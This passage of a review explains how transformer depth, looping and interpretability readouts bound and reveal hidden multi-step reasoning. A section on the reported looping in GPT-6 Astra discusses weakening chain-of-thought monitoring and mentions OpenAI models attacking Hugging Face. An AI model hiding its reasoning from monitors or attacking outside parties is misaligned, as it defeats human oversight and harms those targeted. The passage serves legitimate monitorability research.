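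In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal show that the swapping task becomes solvable if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. The reason is much the same as in the company example. Two neighbouring swaps combine into one rearrangement, two rearrangements combine into another, and after ten rounds a thousand swaps have been reduced to a single rearrangement. Logarithmic depth is also enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a network.

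Written reasoning adds much more if there is enough of it. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal found that written steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, an idealised transformer can handle the swapping task, for instance by writing down the new order after each swap. If it can grow as any polynomial in the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation.

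Some of those problems appear to have no parallel shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions with partly random results. If widely believed conjectures are true, no circuit of logarithmic depth can solve this problem in general, so a model should struggle to do much planning of this kind in a single forward pass. Korbak and colleagues argue that a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought. More precisely, this holds for problems whose steps cannot be combined in parallel. A model can compress a chain of lookups, even though it may look just as serial.

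These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't determine whether a particular model can solve a particular problem. A 62-layer model has enough depth for many short chains, including kinds it could not solve at greater length. A correct answer to a four-hop question is therefore compatible with every bound here and doesn't show how the model reached it.

### How looping raises the limit

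A looped model sends its hidden vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, describes a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which has 22 layers. The output of layer 22 goes back into layer 1 for a second pass, so the computation is as deep as a 44-layer model's, but the model stores only 22 layers of weights. Another open model, Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, runs its 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers. In general, k passes through the whole stack multiply the opaque serial depth by k. But Redwood Research points out that looping alone doesn't make a model unusually deep, since 60 layers used twice are about as deep as 120 layers used once.

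Looping also changes the order in which a model can perform steps. Suppose an ordinary model stores the name of Stevie Wonder's mother in layer 8 but doesn't identify the singer until layer 10. It then can't use the stored fact unless a later layer also stores it. In a looped model, layer 8 runs again on the next pass, when the singer's name is available. This fits a result Raschka recounts from the 2025 paper *Beyond Parameters*, in which reusing layers barely changed how much information models memorised but improved their performance on multi-step mathematics.

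Some looped models can vary the number of passes, which gives them something like a human response time. The Universal Transformer (2018) adds up a stopping score at each position and leaves the loop when the total crosses a threshold. A 3.5-billion-parameter model from 2025 can stop once two successive passes give nearly the same prediction for the next token. When its developers tried different numbers of passes, its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short passages, levelled off after about eight, while its scores on mathematics and programming problems improved with more passes.

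Extra passes don't always add extra steps. He, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Looping Beyond Twice* that the gains in large mixture-of-experts models shrink quickly and can turn into losses, which is why earlier work usually stopped at two loops. One cause they identify is that the model tends to pick the same experts on every pass and so repeats itself. Liu (2026) describes a different failure in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, where later passes overwrite correct intermediate deductions and sometimes undo a finished solution. After a change to how the loop retains earlier results, a model with only 7 million parameters kept improving at hard Sudoku puzzles beyond 20,000 effective steps. Sudoku is a narrow task, but this experiment shows how far hidden computation can extend when intermediate results carry over from one pass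 to the next.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The news site The Information published its report about looping in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 1 September 2026, days before the model's release. Hashim says the report relied on an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development".

OpenAI itself has said much less. In the social media post where he put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". The statement, which Raschka reproduces at length, does not mention looping. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to the same post. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited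 its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. That would confirm some looping, but Kahn paraphrases them rather than quoting them on this point. Raschka considers looping highly likely but still calls it a rumour, noting that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit Pachocki's statement equally well.

If the factor of two is right, it matters more than whether Astra loops. It would rule out designs that multiply depth by a hundred or a thousand, and Hashim infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. Doubling the depth would still be a meaningful increase. A model that took hops one at a time could follow a chain twice as long, and one that used the doubling method could go from 8 hops in three rounds to 64 in six. Redwood Research estimates that even a twofold increase from looping would equal years of growth in depth at the usual pace. OpenAI has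 never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders cannot convert the ratio into an absolute depth.

Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading chains of thought had been one of the only ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Several others worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They expected competitors to copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

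In Astra's system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was somewhat harder to monitor than its predecessor's, mostly because it was shorter and less informative. Raschka argues that looping need not be the cause, since a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it writes less. Within OpenAI's previous generation, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and Raschka doubts that anyone finds Sol much less interpretable as a result.

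The comparison shows that reasoning can get shorter without looping, so short text alone isn't enough to infer a looped architecture. Looping may still have made a difference in Astra. Raschka also suggests that capable models write less partly because they can do more of the computation internally, which is close to what the safety researchers fear, whatever the architecture. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

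OpenAI has since said more about the general problem than about Astra. The November study that Pachocki co-wrote has a finding about architecture that is in some tension with September's assurance, but the study's summary doesn't name the changes that improve reasoning without a chain of thought. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

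Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including unreleased ones, as a multiple of an open model's depth. Outsiders could then learn a model's depth without seeing its design. Third parties would check the figures, if necessary by interviewing employees.

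## Measuring the layer at which an answer appears

A network's depth limits how many dependent steps a forward pass can contain. To find out which steps a particular pass did contain, researchers have to choose a method for reading the vectors between layers and a criterion for when an answer has appeared. Depending on these choices, a model can seem to reach "Stevie Wonder" early, late or not at all on the same question.

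### Four ways to read a middle layer

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, is the simplest readout. It takes the residual stream at one position after layer l and applies the model's own output step to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain it by writing the model's final scores as

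final scores = W × norm(h(l) + everything the later layers add)

Here norm is the rescaling step before the output, and W is the matrix that turns a vector into a score for every token. The logit lens sets the later additions to zero:

logit lens scores = W × norm(h(l))

Converting the scores to probabilities gives a ranked list of tokens for each layer and position. The method needs no training or labelled examples. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where a philosophy student tried it on Llama-3.1-8B with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly at several layers before "co", presumably the start of "copilot", ranked first at the final layer.

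The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, because a vector from a middle layer may not be in the format that the output step expects:

tuned lens scores = W × norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

Belrose and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train the matrix A(l) and the vector b(l) on ordinary text. They minimize the KL divergence between the model's final probabilities, p, and the lens's probabilities, q. This divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens, and it is zero when p and q are identical. The training target is the model's prediction, not the correct answer, so learning facts missing from the model would not reduce the divergence.

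A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden vectors with known labels. To probe for a song's singer, the researcher would run the model on prompts about many songs, save the vector at the end of each title and label it with the singer's name. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant to get a score for each singer. A more complex probe puts one or more extra layers between the vector and the scores. Training a separate probe on each layer of the model gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, point out that the researcher has to fix the list of possible answers in advance, which is hard when there are many.

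Patchscopes, their own method, lets the model describe the vector in words:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the vector at one layer and position.
2. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder and invites a description. Liu and colleagues use a few names with one-line descriptions, such as Syria and Samsung, followed by an x.
3. Run the model on the second prompt up to a chosen layer, and replace the placeholder's vector with the saved one.
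4. Let the model finish and write a continuation, then check whether the continuation contains the name.

A lens returns single tokens. Biran and colleagues note that Patchscopes returns a sentence instead. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Patchscopes to follow the last token of "Alexander the Great" through the layers. The output described Great Britain at first, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander.

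### Turning a curve into one number

A readout gives a value for every layer. Researchers reduce these values to a single depth in at least four ways:

- The first layer at top rank is the first layer where the answer is the readout's leading candidate. A looser version accepts any place in the top five or ten.
- A probability threshold picks out the first layer where the answer's probability reaches a fixed value, such as 50%.
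- The saturation layer is the first layer from which the leading candidate stays the same through to the end.
- Resolution depth is the average depth at which the answer's probability changes, with larger changes counting for more.

Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, introduced resolution depth to help predict how long people take to read a word. They define it using surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability, which is high for an unlikely answer. In a model with L layers, let s(i) be the answer's surprisal after layer i, and s(0) its surprisal before the first layer. Then

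D = Σ [(i − ½)/L × |s(i) − s(i−1)|] / Σ |s(i) − s(i−1)|

where both sums run over the layers from 1 to L. D lies between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 if every layer changes the surprisal by the same amount.

Suppose an eight-layer model answers "Lula", and a readout gives these values:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Lula" | 1/65,536 | 1/256 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
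| Surprisal in bits | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Leading candidate? | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

"Lula" first becomes the top prediction in layer 3. Another name replaces it in layer 4, so the saturation layer is 5. The probability of "Lula" doesn't reach 50% until layer 7. The surprisal changes by 8, 4, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0 bits, which makes D about 0.22, equivalent to a depth of 1.7 layers. The answer therefore appears at 1.7, 3, 5 or 7, depending on the measure, and all four figures are correct.

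They differ because rank depends on the probabilities of competing words, while surprisal depends on ratios between probabilities. A name can rank first with a probability of 25% or second with 40%. A rise from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 256 lowers surprisal eight times as much as a rise from 25% to 50%, so resolution depth can be low even when the answer becomes the top prediction much later. Riccio and Maturo also considered the depth at which 90% of the change is complete. Predictions from the tuned lens keep changing until the output, so that point fell in the top fifth of the network for 60% to 89% of words, depending on the model. This measure therefore does little to distinguish between words.

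Studies of hidden steps also need a depth for the intermediate answer, which is harder to measure. "Stevie Wonder" is not what the model outputs after "is", so the name has no saturation layer at that position. Its probability may rise and then fall as later layers overwrite it, and resolution depth would average the rise with the fall. Researchers therefore have to use measures of first appearance. Liu and colleagues, for example, record the earliest layer at which each name appears in the Patchscopes text. These measures are the most vulnerable to false detections, since a single one in a low layer can change the result.

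### Why an answer can seem to appear too early

A probe can learn to compute the answer itself. Suppose the vector at "Superstition" encodes only the title. A probe with enough capacity could memorise who sang each song in its training data, and then output "Stevie Wonder" at a layer where the model had not yet retrieved the singer.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes memorise. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from an older language model called ELMo. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence. The random labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

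| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe's hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe far better at memorising. In ELMo, accuracy was slightly higher at the first layer than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher at the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that memorising is easier at the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there. Comparing layers by accuracy alone could therefore place a result too low in the network.

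*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a score that reflects both a probe's accuracy and how complex it has to be. On this view, researchers should measure how easily a probe can extract the singer, since a powerful enough probe may always succeed.

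Patchscopes can produce a similar error without any training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the computation after the replacement can add information. The second run lacks the rest of the original prompt, but it can still use any fact stored in the model's weights. Given a vector that encodes only "Superstition", the model might write that it is a song by Stevie Wonder. The hop from song to singer would then have happened in the second run, but the output would wrongly suggest that it happened in the first.

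With the tuned lens, the trouble comes from the training target. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared it with the logit lens and with a new readout of their own, the Jacobian lens, on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Jacobian lens replaces the later layers with a matrix J(l), which estimates how a small change at layer l would alter the final vectors at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts:

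Jacobian lens scores = W × norm(J(l) h(l))

On a question with the intermediate answer Mars and the final answer red, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but returned meaningless fragments in layers below 58% of the network's depth. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the depth onwards. A researcher using only the tuned lens might conclude that the model had skipped Mars, but the Jacobian lens would show a sequence of steps in the same forward pass.

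Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens picks up early signs of what kind of word is coming and then returns the most likely word of that kind. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b(l), which is the same for every prompt. The Jacobian lens was better at recovering known intermediate answers on all six of their sets of prompts, though only modestly better than the logit lens on multi-hop questions. Its advantage may not extend to small models. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that it performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The ranking also depends on the measure, since Gurnee and colleagues found the Jacobian lens worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of the network.

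Any readout is more likely to be right by chance when there are few possible answers. If the answer is a single digit and a readout picks a digit at random in each of ten layers, it has a 65% chance of being right at least once. Questions about colours, countries and months have the same problem to a lesser degree.

Names can also turn up by accident. Liu and colleagues found that Patchscopes text from low layers is noisy and may mention a relevant name for no good reason. They repeated the procedure three times for each question and combined the results. Repetition helps to catch a name that is really there, but it also gives chance more opportunities. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of producing the name by accident, and the tries are independent. Three tries in each of ten layers make 30, so

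chance of at least one false detection = 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

A small error rate, such as the 2% used here as an illustration, can distort an average. If the model really produced the name in layer 11 every time, the false detections in the ten layers below would fall at about layer 5 on average, and the mean layer of emergence would be about 8.

The distortion may affect one name more than the other. Stevie Wonder is famous, so the model may mention him by chance far more often than his mother. If the rate for "Lula" were 0.1% per try, the chance of a false detection in the same ten layers would be only 3%. The singer would then tend to appear before the mother even if the model had computed both at the same layer. Requiring the name in at least two of the three tries at a layer would reduce the singer's chance of a false detection from 45% to about 1%. The reduction would be smaller if the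 same errors tended to recur across the three tries, which they might because all three start from the same vector. Liu and colleagues instead filtered the text by sentence similarity, and they report results with and without the filter.

### Why an answer can seem to appear too late

A middle layer may hold an answer in a format that the output step can't decode. Belrose and colleagues tested both lenses on a passage given to GPT-Neo-2.7B. The logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21, but the tuned lens did. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top candidate was often the input token in more than half the layers. The researchers also found that the statistical structure of the vectors differs more between layers that are further apart. An answer could therefore be present for many layers before the logit lens returned it, and the layer where it appeared would mark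 a change of format.

The logit lens is also biased towards some tokens and against others. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the averages from the model's final layer. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was about 4 to 5 bits, as if the lens typically understated the probability of the tokens the model predicts by a factor of 16 to 32. If it understated "Lula" by a factor of 16, a probability of 50% would appear as 3%, below any reasonable threshold. A different bias for "Stevie" could reverse the order in which the two names appear.

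Names that take several tokens cause another delay. Lincroft and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A lens shows one token at a time, and the first token of a name may be ambiguous, since "Stevie" could also be the start of "Stevie Nicks". Researchers can use only single-token answers, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they compared the lenses, but that excludes most people's full names. Riccio and Maturo add up the surprisal of a word's tokens, each read at its own position with the preceding tokens already in the text. This works only for words that are in the text, which rules out an unwritten bridge entity. Patchscopes can return a full name, but it may add information that was not in the activation it decodes.

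Even the best lens may not work in the lowest layers. Gurnee and colleagues got no meaningful results from any of the three lenses in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. If the model looked up a singer there, a lens would at best show the name at the later layer where it first became readable.

### Ordered settling in untrained networks

Some regularities in the order of answers have nothing to do with reasoning. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extended the saturation layer to lower-ranked candidates. For each place in the final ranking, they found the layer after which the candidate in that place no longer changes. In one example from GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, "toy" settled into first place at layer 44, "ball" into second at layer 45 and "ribbon" into third at layer 46. Across 60,000 tokens of news text, the top candidates tended to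 settle in this order. The researchers found the same tendency in an image model and, for the top three candidates, in a speech model.

They then repeated the test on a GPT2-XL with random weights. Its top candidates still tended to settle in order, down to fourth place. The effect was weaker than in the trained model but statistically significant. Lioubashevski and colleagues attribute it to the architecture. It may also be partly statistical, because the top token can only move down while a token in third place can move up or down, and because scores near the top of a ranking are usually further apart.

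For a two-hop question, this tendency could produce a misleading order. If the final ranking at the last position put "Lula" first and "Stevie" second, "Lula" would tend to settle at an earlier layer, whichever name the model had computed first. Ordered saturation layers are therefore weak evidence of step-by-step reasoning unless the ordering is clearly stronger than in an untrained network.

### Decodable, used and absent

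Even a readout that identified the exact layer at which an answer appears would not show whether the model used that answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses, to be tested with experiments that alter the activation vector, such as activation patching, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks.

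A failed readout also doesn't show that the information is absent. A probe may be too simple to extract it, and a lens covers only part of the vector. When Gurnee and colleagues measured how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents various concepts, the part of each representation that the Jacobian lens could express accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. The lens also missed information that the model used. When they asked the model to continue a passage set in the past, it correctly used the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. When they asked when the events took place, "past" did appear while the model was reading the same passage. The model had the information both times, but only the question about timing brought it into a form that the lens could detect.

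The same could be true of a missing bridge entity, such as the film directors that Khandelwal and Pavlick couldn't find. If readouts with different weaknesses all fail to find the entity, direct recall is more likely, but a hidden step can't be ruled out.

### Controls for a careful study

Most of the errors in timing are measurable. A study that compares the layers at which two answers appear needs several controls:

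- Choose the criterion before looking at the results, then repeat the analysis with others. If the singer comes before the mother only with a 50% threshold, the order may be a product of the threshold.
- Measure the rate of false detections by looking for "Stevie Wonder" in runs on songs by other people, and tighten the criterion until such detections are rare.
- Compare like with like. The two names should be about equally familiar, have the same number of tokens and come from equally large sets of possible answers. Better still, use the same name as the intermediate answer in some questions and as the final answer in others.
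- Give probes a control task, test them on songs that were not in their training data, and use the simplest probe that works. Barez and colleagues also advise repeating the training with different random seeds and different splits of the data.
- Check whether Patchscopes is making the hop itself. If a song's title is a single token, such as "Imagine", its vector before the first layer encodes only the word. If the second run still produces "John Lennon" from that vector, the readout has supplied the singer.
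- Run the analysis on an untrained network and on shuffled layers. Riccio and Maturo kept the output in place and put the other layers' readouts in random order, five times over. A result that survives shuffling can't depend on the order of the layers.
- Report how often each name appeared as well as its average layer, as Liu and colleagues do. A name that a readout finds in only a tenth of the questions has an average based on that tenth, which may be the easiest questions or the luckiest hits.

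## The order in which intermediate and final answers appear

The hop-aligned circuits hypothesis makes a prediction that researchers can check with a readout: each result in a chain should become readable at a higher layer than the one before it. "What is the capital of the country where the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' was born?" has four hops, so the prediction is

layer of Stevie Wonder < layer of Lula < layer of the United States < layer of Washington

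The names may appear at different token positions, but a model that derived "Washington" from the singer should still show them in this order, because no layer can use a result from a higher one.

### Two-step tasks that follow the predicted order

Some of the clearest support comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*. They wrote 15 two-step tasks and tested them on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt gave five solved examples and a new item, with no description of the task. One task was to find a word's opposite and capitalise it, turning "fast" into "Slow". Others were to name the capital of the last country in a list, or to give a landmark's country in French.

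The first experiment blocked the model's attention to the examples from a chosen layer upwards, and raised that starting layer with each run. When the block started very low, the model could not work out the task. When it started somewhat higher, the model tended to give an intermediate answer such as "slow". It gave the final answer, "Slow", only when the block started higher still. The accuracy curves for the intermediate and final answers, plotted against the starting layer, cross in an X. The model evidently picked up one rule from the examples before the other.

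They then applied the logit lens at the final position on 500 prompts per task. At each layer, they scored an answer by the reciprocal of its rank (1 for first place, 0.1 for tenth) and averaged the scores. The intermediate answer's average score peaked in the middle layers, and the final answer's score overtook it in later layers.

This order is better evidence of serial reasoning in some tasks than in others. If the task is to give the opposite of "fast" with a capital letter, the model could compute the meaning and the capitalization independently, and a lens would return "slow" until it had done both. In another task, the model had to write a capital city in lower case. "Paris" is a far more common token than "paris", so a lens might favour it in the middle layers even without serial reasoning. Naming the capital of the last country in a list is a better test, because the answer depends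 on which country is last. Even there, the model could look up every capital in parallel and then select one.

A third experiment tested whether the model forms a separate, reusable representation of each step. Yang, Li and colleagues averaged the vector at the final position over many prompts for a two-step task. They inserted the average into prompts for just one of the steps, without examples, and measured how much of the benefit of examples it restored:

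strength = (accuracy with the vector − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the average strength was 0.66 on six representative tasks and about 0.60 on all 15 in the full results. One step usually transferred much better than the other. When the task was to name a landmark's country in French, the vector restored 93% of the benefit for naming the country and 2% for translating. This is good evidence that the vector encodes one of the steps, but much weaker evidence that it encodes both.

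The researchers also repeated the blocking experiment on 69 realistic prompts from TRACE, a test of following complex instructions, but hid only the constraints, such as a required format or tone. Scores for format rose sharply when the block started between layers 17 and 20, while scores for tone and required content rose gradually. These constraints don't depend on one another, so the result concerns the depth at which a model absorbs different instructions and has little bearing on chains. Yang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they chose steps of clearly different kinds, which probably made the X easier to see, and that larger models may behave differently.

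### Layer-order inversion on longer chains

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on chains of real-world facts. They used MQuAKE, a collection of questions with two to four hops that records every intermediate answer, and two models, GPT-J-6B (28 layers) and Llama 3 8B (32 layers). For the main analysis they kept questions where the model answered both the whole question and each separate hop correctly. They applied Patchscopes at the last token of the subject, such as the song's title, and at the last token of the question, and recorded the first layer at which each name appeared:

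| Model | Hops | Correct questions | First bridge, at the subject | First bridge, at the last token | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 7.81 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 9.91 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 13.00 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 11.81 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 17.75 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 19.43 | 4.24 |

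On two-hop questions, Llama 3 behaved as the hypothesis predicts. On average, the bridge appeared at layer 4.61 at the subject, and the answer appeared at layer 10.11 at the last token. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.24 on average, before the first bridge at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. If these averages reflect when Llama 3 computed each name, the model had some way to compute the answer without using the first bridge.

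The inversion looks more common at some token positions than at others. At the last token alone, the answer came before the first bridge in five of the six rows, including Llama 3's two-hop questions. But a model that finds the singer at the title doesn't need to copy the name to the end of the question, so a late or missing copy there is weak evidence against serial reasoning. The comparison with the subject position is more relevant, and there the answer came first in only one row. In GPT-J, the bridge came first even on four-hop questions, appearing at layer 5.37 while the answer appeared at 9.47.

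Each average also covers only the questions where Patchscopes found that particular name, so 4.24 and 5.61 may describe different sets of questions. Liu and colleagues addressed this by counting individual questions in Llama 3 where both the first bridge and the answer were readable:

| Hops | Questions with both readable | Answer strictly earlier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% | 32–43% |
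| 3 | 185 | 46% | 39–53% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% | 61–77% |

Liu and colleagues don't specify which token positions they compared to get these counts, but the rise from two hops to four is too large to be sampling error. They write that they saw no inversion in two-hop queries. That describes the averages, but the table shows that more than a third of the individual two-hop questions were inverted. An average in the predicted order can therefore hide a mixture of inverted and non-inverted questions, much as in the alternate-pathways model of response times.

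### The recall-and-extract account

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by proposing that a model recalls facts in two ways at once. In vertical recall, the MLPs at one position retrieve facts about whatever the vector there represents, such as the singer of a song from its title, and perhaps then the singer's mother. In horizontal recall, the words that have accumulated by a later position make some answers likely before the model has worked through the chain. By the end of the question about "Superstition", the mention of an American song and the words "capital" and "country" make Washington a likely answer. Attention in the deeper layers then extracts the answer from what the model has recalled.

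They express the idea as a sum over routes. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of getting each hop right and q is the probability that direct recall gives the right answer, then

P(answer) ≈ P(hop by hop) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ + P(direct) × q + other routes

If each hop succeeds 90% of the time, the hop-by-hop route succeeds 81% of the time on two hops and 66% on four. Direct recall therefore produces a larger share of correct answers as chains get longer, provided that q doesn't fall just as fast. The account doesn't specify how q changes with length or how often a model takes each route, so it is consistent with a normal order, an inverted one or any mixture. This makes it hard to refute from order alone.

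To test whether early recall at the last token affects the answer, Liu and colleagues ran the model normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's input vector. In a third run, they left the input intact but replaced one internal activation with its value from the noisy run. They measured that activation's contribution by how much the correct answer's probability dropped.

In GPT-J, early-layer activations at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject, and increasingly so on longer chains. In Llama 3, they mattered much less than those at the subject. Liu and colleagues conclude that early recall acts as an intuition-like signal, which weaker models rely on more. But the layer averages don't fit this explanation well. At the subject, the answer appeared before the first bridge on average only in Llama 3, where early activations at the end of the question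 had little effect. Those activations had more effect in GPT-J, but there the answer did not appear before the bridge on average. The noise experiment also doesn't show what an activation contributes. An early vector at the last token might encode what kind of subject the question is about, and losing that information would hurt the answer even if the vector never encoded the answer.

### Other explanations for the inversion

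Chance detections could produce early answers, and some of Llama 3's averages are hard to explain any other way. On three-hop questions, Patchscopes detected the final answer at the subject position at layer 2.63 on average, but didn't detect the subject there until layer 5.34. GPT-J's figures were similar, at 2.55 and 5.74. A model could hardly have followed three hops from a name it had not yet pieced together from its tokens. It might have guessed from the rest of the question, or the readout might have produced the right name by accident.

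Liu and colleagues' Patchscopes prompt makes accidental matches more likely, because each of its example descriptions mentions a place or a nationality. A model completing this pattern from an uninformative vector might well name a country. If long chains end in countries more often than short ones, chance alone would make inversions more frequent on long chains.

Of Liu and colleagues' two similarity filters, one discarded the 90% of Patchscopes text least similar to the question across the whole dataset, and the other discarded the least similar 90% for each question. For four-hop questions in Llama 3, the results were:

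| | First bridge, at the subject | Second bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5.61 | 5.59 | 4.24 |
| Filter across the dataset | 5.93 | 3.33 | 5.76 |
| Filter within each question | 5.88 | 2.54 | 5.10 |

The answer still came before the first bridge, but the dataset-wide filter reduced the gap from 1.37 layers to 0.17. With either filter, the second bridge came before both the first bridge and the answer. This order still conflicts with a strict hop-by-hop account, in which the second bridge should depend on the first, but the answer no longer preceded every intermediate result. The filters may also miss the most troublesome errors, because a stray mention of a country can look similar to a question about countries.

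The choice of questions also matters. GPT-J correctly answered 42 of 680 four-hop questions (6%) along with all their hops, and Llama 3 did so for 275 of 840 (33%). On two-hop questions, the shares were 21% and 46%. Answering each hop correctly on its own doesn't show that a model used the hops together, so the long questions that a small model gets right may disproportionately be those with a shortcut. If so, inversions might be common on long chains because the sample contains few questions that need every hop.

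Direct recall, chance and selection could each account for part of the trend, and the published figures don't separate them. The study does show that a readout often recovers the answer before the first bridge, so the regular order seen in simpler two-step tasks can't be assumed to hold for longer questions.

### What predicts which route a model takes

Khandelwal and Pavlick found evidence that models solve chains of the same length in different ways. They designed 18 two-step tasks, including chains of facts, translation and arithmetic. Their prompts gave ten examples in question-and-answer form without naming the relations. Earlier studies, such as Biran and colleagues', had spelled out both relations, which might make a model more likely to take the steps in turn.

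Khandelwal and Pavlick scored each example by the best reciprocal rank that the intermediate value reached at any layer, according to the logit lens. In Llama 3 3B, twelve tasks had enough correct answers to analyze, and 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The intermediate value left a trace in nearly every example of finding Spanish opposites and in almost none of finding directors' birth years, but scores varied more when the task was to add 100 to a number and double the result. The researchers call the route with a trace "compositional" and the one without "direct."

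The best predictor of the route was the geometry of the model's input and output vectors. For each task they looked for a single vector v that would take every input to its answer:

output vector of the answer ≈ input vector of x + v

They fitted v on 100 examples and measured how closely the sum pointed towards the right output vector on the rest. Tasks that fitted this rule better showed weaker traces of the intermediate value. A straight line accounted for about 65% of the variation across tasks (r² = 0.65), and in four other models r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75. One intuitive reading is that a model doesn't have to compute the director if one fixed shift already leads from the film to roughly the right year.

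The relationship was weaker, with an r² of 0.30, using a version of Patchscopes instead of the logit lens. The fit may also partly reflect how similar a task's answers are, since a single shift can land near all of them if they are close together. For example, Llama 3 splits the birth year 1942 into "194" and "2", and the analysis used only the first token of each answer, so finding the right decade was enough.

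Across tasks, the strength of the trace accounted for only 22% of the variation in the model's accuracy, and between 8% and 45% in the other models. When Khandelwal and Pavlick pooled all the tasks, correct answers showed a clear peak for the intermediate value and wrong answers a much fainter one. Within individual tasks, however, wrong answers often had strong traces too, and the researchers attribute the pooled difference mainly to the mix of tasks in each group. The pooled difference is therefore weak evidence that the model fails when it skips the middle step. Averaging layers of emergence over different kinds of questions can mislead in the same way.

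### Order in larger models

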